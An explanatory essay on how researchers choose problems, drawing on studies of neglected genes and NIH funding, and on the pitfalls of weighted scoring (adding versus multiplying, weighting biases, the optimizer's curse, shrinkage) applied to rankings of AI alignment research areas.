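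Importance does influence which problems scientists choose. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as others to show genetic signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, likewise found that yeast biologists tended to study important subjects earlier, though they preferred familiar subjects to new ones. But importance explains only part of the choice. Stoeger and colleagues could predict how much the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had spent on each gene with a correlation of 0.70, using the gene's basic features and the history of research on its counterparts. Known links to disease alone gave a correlation of only 0.43.

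Scientists did not study the gene C1orf106 until shortly before 2018, although it had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. More broadly, 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full paper, but biologists already had data that could help them plan experiments on 83% of those. Better tools had removed much of the original obstacle to studying such genes, yet biologists still neglected them. Stoeger and colleagues also warn that young scientists who take up little-known genes may be risking their careers. Even research funded by the NIH's exploratory grants, which don't require preliminary results, showed the usual concentration, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the publications.

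A later analysis, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, identifies the stage at which scientists drop these genes. Large experiments that measure thousands of genes at once often turn up neglected ones. The scientists running them then leave those genes out when they summarize and write up their results, and later researchers don't return to them. In such cases scientists neglect a problem after finding evidence that it matters, when they decide which results to discuss. Hamming's lunchtime question about important problems doesn't catch this because it applies earlier, when scientists choose what to work on.

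### The price of a new topic

Funders can offer money to attract scientists to neglected topics. The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but sometimes it sets money aside for a particular one and invites applications. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money funders would need by comparing how scientists responded to the amount on offer and to the topic's similarity to their earlier work.

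To measure similarity, he used an algorithm that looks for subjects two documents share. Subject j has a weight w(j,a) in document a, which is larger when the subject appears often in a and smaller when it is common across all documents. The similarity of documents a and b is the sum of w(j,a) × w(j,b) over all subjects, so two papers score highly if a rare subject appears often in both.

Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against an immune-deficiency virus, also in monkeys, would be about as far from the Zika trial as an average scientist's next project is from her last. Most outsiders would struggle to see that the virologist had changed topic. Myers estimates that the average project would need four times the expected funding to be as attractive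 as the close one. The abstract of an early version of his paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year.

Scientists very close to a topic dominated the response. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic affected a scientist's decision to apply about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

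NIH staff told Myers that they use these invitations to fill gaps in their portfolio, so scientists may have wanted some of the extra money because the topics were unattractive, rather than because they had to switch. Requests from Congress probably steer invitations towards topics that scientists already find promising, which would have the opposite effect. Myers found that the scientists who pursued these grants may have been productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost. A funder might therefore do well to pay for work on a neglected topic, as long as some good researchers already work on something close to it.

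### What carries over to alignment

Changing topics is probably easier in alignment than in biomedicine. A single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000 and may be useless for the next project, whereas alignment researchers can use much of the same code and computing power to study many different questions. Perez dropped his main project after one productive weekend, but a virologist with a colony of monkeys could hardly switch so quickly. Still, a researcher who has spent three years on interpretability also has collaborators, habits of thought and a reputation in that field, and these are just as hard to transfer to a new topic as they are in biology. Even when Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course, it was partly looking for a nearby topic where its existing skills would help.

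The argument for more adventurous choices is weaker in a young field. Rzhetsky, quoted by UChicago Medicine, said concentrating on a small part of the network works in new fields because many nearby experiments still reveal something. This supports Perez's habit of trying quick experiments when a new model comes out. But with AI agents running many of the experiments, an area of alignment research could mature in months instead of decades.

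A new field can still inherit old habits. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* examined work on a new disease that many scientists were urgently studying. Large experiments had identified human genes that were likely to matter in the infection, but researchers still tended to ignore those that had received little attention before the pandemic. The analysis came early, so later work may have filled some gaps. People who come to alignment from machine learning presumably favor the methods they already know in the same way.

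Career rewards are harder to compare. Many alignment researchers work for companies or on short fellowships, and nobody has measured how much citations matter to them. Few have anything like tenure. If Myers and Tham's result holds for them, extending fellowships from three months to a year will make their work less rushed, but may not make it bolder unless the fellows also know they will have a job afterwards.

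The long-run success of novel papers is worth less in alignment if powerful AI arrives soon. A chemistry discovery can still be a fine result if other researchers take ten years to recognize it. That would be too late for work that has to affect AI systems built in the next few years, so an alignment researcher may need to spend part of her time persuading others to use what she found.

Alignment also has far fewer funders than biomedicine, so each one has more influence over what people study. The NIH's experience with genes shows that a funder who wants unfamiliar work can't count on getting it by calling a programme exploratory. The funder would also have to decide which problems are neglected, which is harder in alignment than in biology. Biologists can go down a list of genes and find one that is strongly linked to a disease but that hardly anyone has written about. Alignment researchers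 have no complete list of problems, and no measure of importance that is independent of the opinions of the people already choosing problems.

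## How does a weighted score rank research directions?

Alignment researchers have no independent measure of importance, so those who use a weighted score have to build it from opinions. Changing the formula can also change the ranking, even when every rating stays the same.

### The steps

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, describes the usual method. Decision-makers list the options and the criteria, rate each option on each criterion, and give each criterion a weight. They then combine the weighted ratings into one score per option and rank the options by score. Finally, they vary the ratings and weights to see whether the ranking changes.

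For example, a researcher has a year to spend on interpretability, scalable oversight or multi-agent safety. She chooses importance, tractability and neglectedness as her criteria and rates each direction from 1 to 5 on all three. She gives importance half the weight in the score and the other two a quarter each.

She could easily get the weights wrong. British guidance on spending decisions, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends basing each weight on how much the gap between the best and worst options matters. Someone buying a family car may care most about safety, but if the available cars are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it can't help the buyer choose. Similarly, if the researcher thinks all three problems are about equally important, she should give importance a low weight.

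In the guidance's worked example, the second of four criteria carries half the weight, and option A scores 85 points to option C's 78.5. If that criterion's weight rises to 60% and two others lose five percentage points each, C leads by 83 to 82.5.

Under the guidance, trained facilitators should help people agree on the ratings and weights. The guidance distinguishes this procedure from "simple scoring and weighting", which breaks the government's rules because it lacks transparency and objectivity. Officials may use the full procedure only to narrow down a long list, and must then compare costs with benefits or effectiveness. The published ratings of alignment research are closer to simple scoring.

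### Adding and multiplying

There are two common ways to combine the ratings. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are an option's ratings and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights, which add up to 1, the two formulas are:

Additive score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

Multiplicative score = r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂ × r₃^w₃

With invented ratings, they recommend different directions:

| Direction | Importance (weight ½) | Tractability (weight ¼) | Neglectedness (weight ¼) | Additive score | Multiplicative score |
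|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.75 | 3.16 |
| Scalable oversight | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.13 |
| Multi-agent safety | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.50 | 3.46 |

If a researcher adds her ratings for each direction, interpretability ranks first because its high importance makes up for its crowdedness. If she multiplies them instead, multi-agent safety ranks first because none of its ratings is very low.

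Tofallis (2014) explains in *Add or multiply?* that adding assumes a fixed exchange rate between criteria. With these weights, one extra point of importance is always worth two points of tractability, whether tractability falls from 5 to 3 or from 3 to 1. Tofallis compares this to assuming that someone who will work eight hours a day for $50 an hour will also work twenty hours a day at the same rate. Multiplying instead assumes a fixed exchange rate between percentage changes. Raising neglectedness from 1 to 2 increases a direction's multiplicative score by 19%, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases the score by only about 6%.

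Adding scores also works against balanced options. Suppose one option scores 9 and 1 on two criteria, another scores 1 and 9, and a third scores 4 on both. The third can't win by addition, whatever the weights, but if the ratings are multiplied with equal weights, it wins with 16 against 9 for each of the others. Tofallis mentions a Polish law that required public bodies to state their weights for choosing between bids. These bodies soon found that they had to accept either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive.

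Multiplying usually makes more sense for research, because a problem that nobody can make progress on isn't worth working on, however important it is. Hamming made the same point about antigravity. But multiplying ratings from 1 to 5 doesn't rule out such a problem. Suppose the researcher adds a hopeless project that would solve everything and nobody has started, and rates it 5 for importance, 1 for tractability and 5 for neglectedness. Its additive score is 4.00, higher than all three real directions, and its multiplicative score is 3.34, still higher than two of them. A tractability of 0 would make its multiplicative score 0, but her scale starts at 1.

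Multiplication requires what Tofallis calls a ratio scale, on which zero means none of the quantity and 4 means twice as much as 2. Money and length are measured on ratio scales, but most ratings from 1 to 5 aren't, and neither are temperatures in Celsius, since 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10.

### How the three factors fit together

Importance, tractability and neglectedness can be defined as quantities with a true zero. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed the three-factor approach around 2013, at what later became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the factors exact definitions in late 2014:

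- **Importance** = good done / % of the problem solved
- **Tractability** = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value of money spent on the problem.

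Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on scalable oversight. Suppose also that solving 1% of the problem would do 10,000 units of good, and that a 1% increase in spending would solve 0.1% of it. An extra $100,000 is a 1% increase, so it would solve 0.1% of the problem and do 1,000 units of good, or 0.01 units per dollar. Multiplying the formula's three factors gives the same answer, because importance is 10,000 units of good per 1% of the problem solved, tractability is 0.1% solved per 1% increase in spending, and neglectedness is a 0.00001% increase in spending per extra dollar.

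If the world spent only $1 million a year, neglectedness would be ten times higher, and an extra dollar would do ten times as much good as long as a 1% increase in spending still solved 0.1% of the problem. That condition holds when progress grows with the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling achieves as much as the last. It fails for a direction that needs three people to build shared software before anyone can produce anything. The formula is still true there, but tractability changes with the number of people, so nobody can rate tractability and neglectedness separately. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that these definitions give neglectedness too much weight. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with a factor called leverage, which also covers problems where returns are constant or increasing.

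The three quantities are hard to estimate directly, so *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, turns them into scores. Every two extra points represent a tenfold increase in the quantity being scored. For example, a problem that gets $100 million a year scores 6 for neglectedness, and one that gets $10 million scores 8. Because the scores are logarithmic, adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities, so an additive score is sound as long as the raters stick to the scale.

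The scores are still very rough. 80,000 Hours treats a difference of three points or less between two problems as a close call, and three points on this scale is a factor of about 32. The charity also notes that narrowly defined problems tend to score higher. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. A researcher who compares "interpretability" with one carefully chosen project in multi-agent safety will have the same difficulty, because the project is defined more narrowly.

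Multiplying ratings from 1 to 5 that have no quantities attached doesn't give good done per dollar, so nobody can compare the result with a cost. The ratings also compress large differences into a small range. The 80,000 Hours scale for importance covers a factor of 100 million, while a rating of 5 is at most five times a rating of 1.

### Twelve areas in 2022

In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and a co-author rated 12 areas of AI safety from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Transparency, which included much of what researchers now call interpretability, got three dots for importance. It got only one for neglectedness, because it already had plenty of funding, and one for tractability, because researchers had struggled to find a solid approach. Power-averseness, or getting models to avoid gaining more power than they need, got three dots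 for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability.

Hendrycks and his co-author didn't combine the dots into a single score. Multiplying each area's dots would have given power-averseness 18 and transparency 3, the lowest of the 12 areas. But importance would have had little effect on the ranking, because nine of the areas got three dots for it.

The reasons given for the dots show that people can interpret a criterion loosely. The post gave machine learning for cyberdefense three dots for neglectedness on the grounds that security researchers were short of computing power. That shortage may be a good reason to fund them, but it doesn't show that few people work on the problem.

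### A ranking of 105 areas

The most detailed attempt to score this kind of research came from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) in *Expert Survey*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written key papers on those areas, to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded. Each chose the categories they knew about, producing 546 assessments, about five per area.

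Respondents said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra, targeted investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

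O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability and called the result its "promise", with a maximum of 25. The tractability statement partly covers neglectedness, which isn't a separate factor, because it is about what extra money would achieve. If the two ratings measured real quantities, their product would be the good done per extra $10 million.

The scores show how strongly respondents agree that an area would reduce severe harm. A respondent who thinks the area could prevent a few hundred deaths and one who thinks it could prevent human extinction can both strongly agree and give it a 5.

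Tests and monitoring scored highest. The table shows the five most promising areas and three others. The last column gives their ranks if importance is squared before multiplying.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Published rank | Rank with importance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 | 3 |
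| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 | 2 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 | 4 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 5 | 6 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 12 | 5 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 41 | 27 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 | 28 |

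The top area is about predicting which new abilities will appear as models grow. Classical theory of how neural networks learn came last.

The researcher choosing between three directions would find multi-agent safety ranked well above interpretability and scalable oversight. All six of its areas ranked between 7th and 18th, while the areas listed under interpretability ranged from 13th to 60th and those under scalable oversight from 32nd to 69th. But different people rated each category, and many of them presumably worked in it, so the gap may partly reflect how generously each group scored.

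### Recalculating the ranking

Squaring importance gives it twice the weight of tractability. This moves "Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning", the study of how language models reason internally, from 12th to 5th. O'Brien and colleagues weighted the two equally because they thought a priority area should do well on both. One argument for squaring importance is that it probably varies more than tractability. On the 80,000 Hours scale, importance can vary by a factor of 100 million, while solvability, its version of tractability, can vary by only 10,000. If raters fit both ranges into the same five points, squaring importance restores the difference. The 80,000 Hours scale covers global problems of every kind, though, so the right correction within AI safety may be much smaller.

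An area's rank can also change with the numbers assigned to the answers or with one person's rating. If "strongly disagree" counted as 0 and "strongly agree" as 4, the same area would fall to 14th, even with every answer unchanged. Only three people rated its importance, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5 on the original scale, it would have ranked 18th. The top four areas stay near the top under all of these formulas, so a funder can rely more on the broad preference for evaluation and monitoring than on any exact rank.

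O'Brien and colleagues also say that their list of the 15 most promising areas includes only those that averaged at least 4.0 on both criteria. But the published list consists of the 15 areas with the highest products, and two of them don't meet that standard. "Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions", in 11th place, averaged 3.86 for tractability, and the study of model reasoning, in 12th, averaged 3.50. Applying the rule would replace them with work on transparency and communication between AI agents (4.00 and 4.25) and on accommodating several value systems at once (4.00 and 4.00).

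### What the budget and time limit leave out

Access control, which includes limiting who can reach a model and through what interface, tied for third in importance but ranked 44th overall because respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions "naturally disadvantage" work that is unlikely to produce usable results within two years, and also disadvantage work that needs much more money. They chose those limits to help funders with near-term decisions. They list important but less tractable areas separately, and suggest larger programmes lasting two to five years for some of the security work.

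A low tractability rating could mean that an area needs $100 million, that it needs ten years, or that nobody knows how to make progress on it at any price. A funder should respond very differently in each case, but respondents rated tractability for only one budget and one period. Asking about a second, larger budget would have helped distinguish them. The researcher with a year of her own time has a different problem, because an area where $10 million would achieve a lot may offer little to one person working alone.

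O'Brien and colleagues also left 29 of the 105 areas out of the ranking because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. These included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Respondents suggested 16 research directions that were not on the list.

One of the 29 was "Automated AI R&D evaluations", which covers tests of whether a model can come up with research ideas, improve algorithms or advance AI by itself. These tests matter much more now that AI agents do a growing share of research. The other three areas in the same category ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, so a few more ratings might well have put this one near the top.

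## What errors does weighted scoring introduce?

People use weighted scores partly because they don't trust their unaided judgement, but someone still has to judge every rating and every weight. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) reviews decades of research on how those judgements go wrong. Some errors are easy to correct once people see the logic. For example, a researcher who is reluctant to drop a project because she has already spent a year on it can leave that year out of the score. Errors in weighting criteria are mostly harder to correct, and people can make them even after a warning.

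### Weights that ignore the range

In an additive score, a criterion's weight should reflect how much the options differ on it, so narrowing a shortlist should change the weights. Suppose a researcher has a long list of directions whose importance runs from 0 to 100 in some unit, and gives importance and tractability half the weight each. She then cuts the less important directions, leaving a range of 80 to 100, and rescales the ratings so that the worst remaining direction again gets 0 and the best gets 10. Each point on the importance scale now represents a fifth as much importance as before. If the range of tractability hasn't changed, importance should fall from 50% of the weight to about 17%.

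Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested whether people make this adjustment. They varied the range of outcomes on a criterion and found that subjects changed the weights by less than the theory requires. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports their average result as 0.34 on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means a full one.

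The size of the error depends on how someone asks for the weights. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. People who simply stated each criterion's importance scored 0.12 on the same index, so they almost ignored the range. Those who used swing weighting, which compares the value of going from worst to best on each criterion, scored 0.62. People who stated how much of one thing they would give up for another scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

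Monat illustrates this error with a car buyer who gives price 70% of the weight and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. The three cars on the shortlist cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the most expensive is the best on everything except price. Rescaling the prices turns the $200 gap into a full ten-point difference, so the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7.0 to 3.0. If the buyer fully adjusts the weights for the narrow price range, price gets about 18% and the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. But if the buyer adjusts only as well as Fischer's subjects did with swing weighting, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

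Monat would set the ends of the scale at the best and worst values the buyer can imagine, regardless of what is on the shortlist, so that a $200 difference stays small. People tend to use most of a scale even when the things they are rating are similar, so a 1-to-5 rating of research directions is less fixed than it looks. Someone with a dozen important directions may spread them from 2 to 5 just to tell them apart. Hendrycks and his co-author avoided this in 2022 by giving nine of their 12 areas the top mark for importance.

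### Splitting a criterion

A criterion can also gain weight when a researcher splits it into more detailed questions. Suppose direction X rates 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, while Y rates 3 and 4. With equal weights, they tie at 3.5. The researcher then replaces tractability with three questions, about data, computing power and collaborators, and gives each direction the same rating on all three as it had for tractability. If she weights the four criteria equally, Y wins by 3.75 to 2.75, although she has learned nothing new about either direction.

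Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the same three objectives, described by three to six criteria. People gave significantly more weight to objectives that were described in more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, though somewhat less when the researchers inferred the weights from judgements of whole options.

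The same error can occur outside the laboratory. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training would reduce it in a real decision about regulating a lake and river. Most of the university students avoided the error, but nearly all the local residents made it, and the weight they gave a topic grew in proportion to the number of parts it had. The students' success may be weak evidence of how they would decide something that mattered to them, because some treated the task as a calculation exercise and tried to minimise the bias.

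Scoring projects by giving one point to each of Sherburn's eleven questions for choosing a project would make this mistake on a large scale. The two questions about the project's effect on the world would get only 18% of the weight.

The usual defence is to set the weights in two stages. The researcher first divides the weight between importance and tractability, then divides tractability's share among its parts, so that tractability keeps the same total however many parts it has. But people dislike giving any main criterion a very large or very small weight, so a minor criterion weighted on its own at the first stage can get too much weight. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) examined 61 environmental and energy decisions and found weights that fit this pattern. The main criteria all had the same number of parts in only five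 of those decisions.

Researchers know less about how splitting a criterion affects one person's weights. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, criticised the early experiments for drawing conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups. When she and her colleagues looked at individuals, splitting a criterion did change its weight, but sometimes lowered it. A researcher who finds she has split a criterion therefore can't just subtract a standard correction. She has to recombine the parts and weight the criterion again.

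### Missing criteria and proxies

People also leave out criteria that matter to them. In experiments reviewed by Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, people struggled to list all their own objectives, even for decisions they cared about, but prompting them with categories helped. An omission can matter more than a poorly chosen weight. In the additive score for the researcher's three directions, interpretability led multi-agent safety by only 3.75 to 3.50. If she forgets neglectedness and keeps the other two weights in proportion, interpretability leads by 4.67 to 3.33.

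People can give a proxy too much weight because it is easier to measure than the thing it represents. In one experiment on pollution controls, participants gave too much weight to emissions compared with the illness that the emissions caused. This is a serious problem for alignment researchers because nearly everything they can measure is a proxy. If a researcher expects half of any improvement on a test to carry over to real systems, she should value a point on the test at half a point of real improvement. Treating the two as equal doubles the test's influence on her choice.

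### Drift towards equal weights

When people divide weight among several criteria, they may start with equal shares and then adjust them too little. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) built a model on this assumption in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* and used it to estimate and correct the resulting distortion in the weights.

Drifting weights can affect the researcher's choice between interpretability and multi-agent safety. If she drifts all the way from putting half the weight on importance to weighting the criteria equally, multi-agent safety scores higher, at 3.67 to 3.33.

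The evidence for this bias is weaker than for the others. Much of it comes from experiments in which people divided money or probabilities, and people may weight criteria differently. Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of the bias in real decisions, but only ten of their cases were suitable for testing it. In Weber and colleagues' splitting experiment, the gap between people's largest and smallest weights grew with the number of criteria.

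Pöyhönen's explanation is that people know how they rank the criteria but not by how much one outweighs another, so they pick round numbers near the method's starting value. In one common method, the least important criterion gets 10 points and people score the others relative to it. With four criteria, somebody might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. Swing weighting starts from 100 for the most important, and the same person might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. The ranking is the same, but the top criterion gets 50% of the weight under the first method and 29% under the second. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan tested these two methods on students choosing a mode of transport, and also found that the starting point affected the answers to different degrees.

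Averaging team members' weights can produce nearly equal weights that none of them wants. If one member puts 80% on importance and 20% on tractability, and another does the reverse, the average is 50% each. Suppose direction A rates 5 on importance and 1 on tractability, B rates 1 and 5, and C rates 3.2 on both. Under the averaged weights, C scores 3.2 and the other two score 3.0, so the team picks C. But the first member would have picked A and the second B, each with a score of 4.2. C may be a good compromise, but the team should know that neither member's own weights favour it.

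### Halo effects and favourite options

Someone who likes a research direction may rate it too highly on every criterion. The psychologist Edward Thorndike called this the halo effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character agreed too closely to be believable. Similarly, in studies of how people judge hazards, those who feel good about a technology tend to think its benefits are large and its risks small, although both can be large.

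Multiplying scores makes the halo effect worse. If a research direction deserves 4 for importance and 2 for tractability, its product is 8. A researcher who is excited about it might add a point to each score, which raises the product to 15.

Adding more criteria protects against rating errors less than it seems to. If the errors in two ratings are independent and each has a variance of 1, the error in their average has a variance of 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the same enthusiasm influenced both ratings, the variance is 0.9, so adding the second rating barely reduces the error.

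Respondents to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues distinguished importance from tractability for some areas. For example, they rated access control much higher on importance than on tractability. But they rated both criteria for each area together, which makes it easier for one rating to influence the other. Rating every area for importance first, and for tractability later, would probably reduce this influence.

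People may also adjust ratings and weights, knowingly or not, to favour an option they have already chosen. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found only anecdotal evidence for this, so nobody knows how large the effect is. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents had favoured their own areas, because the responses were anonymous.

### Ratings that are only ranks

A rating from 1 to 5 is usually ordinal, meaning a 4 is more than a 3 but nobody has said how much more. Suppose each step of importance means ten times as much good, and each step of tractability means three times as much progress. If the ratings are multiplied, a direction rated 5 for importance and 3 for tractability scores 15, while one rated 4 for both scores 16. But the first is worth more than three times as much, because it is ten times better on importance and only three times worse on tractability.

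The error grows when important problems also tend to be hard. The five directions below follow that pattern. The last column gives their true values under the same assumption, scaled so that the least valuable direction is 1.

| Importance | Tractability | Sum | Product | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 123 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 37 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 3.3 |
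| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Adding the ratings gives all five directions the same score. Multiplying them ranks the middle direction first, although the best direction is worth eleven times as much. It also gives the best and worst directions the same score.

Safety managers have argued about this for years, because many of them use risk matrices, which are grids that combine ratings of a hazard's likelihood and severity. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) discusses 24 problems with these grids, including that they can put very different risks in the same category and rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He recommends using real quantities instead. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* similarly points out that rankings based on weighted averages can depend on which scoring scales the analysts choose,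 even when the weights stay fixed.

If the researcher knew the size of each step, she could correct the score by weighting the ratings. A factor of 10 is about twice as large as a factor of 3 on a logarithmic scale, so she would put roughly two-thirds of the weight on importance and one-third on tractability before adding the ratings. That puts the five directions in the right order. But she can't tell how large a step is from answers like "agree" and "strongly agree".

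### The optimizer's curse

Even if every rater is careful and unbiased, the highest score will usually be an overestimate. Every score contains some error, and an option is more likely to come first if its score is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and the estimates are correct on average, with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, even though the option chosen is worth 0.

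The curse weakens when the options really differ, because the best one then tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives these figures for three options:

| Gap between neighbouring true values, in standard errors | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

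The original paper put the disappointment at 0.22 when the gap was one standard error, less than half the correct figure. A consultant, Tim Nieman, noticed the mistake, which came from an error in the simulation.

More options make the winner's curse worse, because it becomes more likely that one of them is badly overrated by chance. With 30 equally good options, the winner's estimate is about two standard errors too high, and with 76 it is about 2.4. O'Brien and colleagues ranked 76 areas. Suppose every area had a true importance of 3.8 and four people rated each one, with a standard deviation of one point between raters. The standard error would be 0.5, so the winner would score about 1.2 points too high, or about 5, the top of the scale. The highest average in the survey was 5.00. The comparison is rough, because some areas had many more raters and nobody could give more than a 5, but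 it means that a perfect average from three people is weak evidence that an area is unusually important.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before seeing it. In practice this pulls every estimate towards the average, and pulls harder when the estimate rests on little data. Statisticians call this shrinkage. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes another paper that used the same kind of analysis, published a year after Smith and Winkler's. According to the post, other researchers cited that paper only three times in 20 years.

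For ratings, the formula is:

Shrunk rating = m + k(x − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here x is the area's average rating, m is the average over all areas, and n is the number of people who rated the area. The variance τ² measures how much the areas really differ, and σ² measures how much people disagree about the same area. When many people rate an area, k is close to 1 and the rating hardly moves, but few raters or a lot of disagreement make k small and move the rating most of the way to m.

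The table applies this to seven areas from the survey. It assumes m = 3.8, τ² = 0.2 and σ² = 1.0. These values are illustrative, not estimated from the survey's data.

| Area | Average importance | Raters | k | Shrunk importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 9 | 0.64 | 4.36 |
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 | 3 | 0.38 | 4.25 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 | 3 | 0.38 | 4.25 |
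| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 7 | 0.58 | 4.25 |
| Detecting previously unmeasured or latent capabilities | 4.38 | 16 | 0.76 | 4.24 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4 | 0.44 | 4.22 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 3 | 0.38 | 4.13 |

After the correction, monitoring AI agents scores higher than the two areas with perfect averages, because nine people rated it. It also scores higher than the nuclear, chemical and biological tests, which had the same average but only three raters. The gap between the highest and lowest of the seven areas shrinks from 0.62 points to 0.23, and five of them are now so close together that a funder would be wrong to rank them.

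The order depends on the assumed variances. If the areas differ more than assumed, the original averages deserve more trust, and the two areas with perfect averages return to the top once τ² rises above about 0.47. The assumed σ² may also be wrong. All three raters gave those two areas a 5, but three people could easily agree by chance. O'Brien and colleagues calculated how much respondents disagreed about each area, so anyone with the full results could estimate both variances instead of assuming them.

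If every area had the same number of raters and the same amount of disagreement, shrinkage would lower the high scores without changing the order. The lower scores would still matter to a funder deciding whether the best area is good enough to fund.

### Dawes's defence of crude formulas

Simple scores can work surprisingly well, despite the many ways they can go wrong. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for them in 1979, drawing on studies in which experts and formulas used the same information to predict outcomes such as how well students would do in graduate school or which diagnosis a psychiatric patient would receive. Formulas with equal weights often did better than the experts. Even formulas with random weights often did, as long as each weight had the right sign, so that better test scores counted in a student's favour.

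Dawes thought that experts are good at knowing which facts matter but bad at combining them. A tired or distracted expert will judge the same file differently on two days, while a formula gives the same answer each time. Monat thinks that people who adjust their weights too little will often still reach the right decision, and that the serious mistakes come when a heavily weighted criterion hardly varies between the options.

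Dawes's results depend on a measured outcome, which alignment researchers don't have. Students eventually get grades, so psychologists could learn that earlier grades and test scores predict later ones, and could check whether the formula beat the experts. There is no record of which alignment projects reduced the risk from AI, so nobody can say whether a high rating for importance or tractability predicts anything. Researchers also disagree about whether some criteria, such as a quick first result, should count for or against a project.

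The second is that options that score well on one criterion usually score well on the others. Good students tend to have both high grades and high test scores, so changing the weights rarely changes who ranks first. But importance and neglectedness often conflict, because many people choose to work on problems they think are important. When an option ranks first on one criterion and near the bottom on another, as interpretability does for the researcher with three choices, the weights can decide the result.

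Many inputs to the formulas that Dawes defended were facts or test results, but a researcher's 1-to-5 rating of importance is the kind of unaided expert judgement that those formulas beat.

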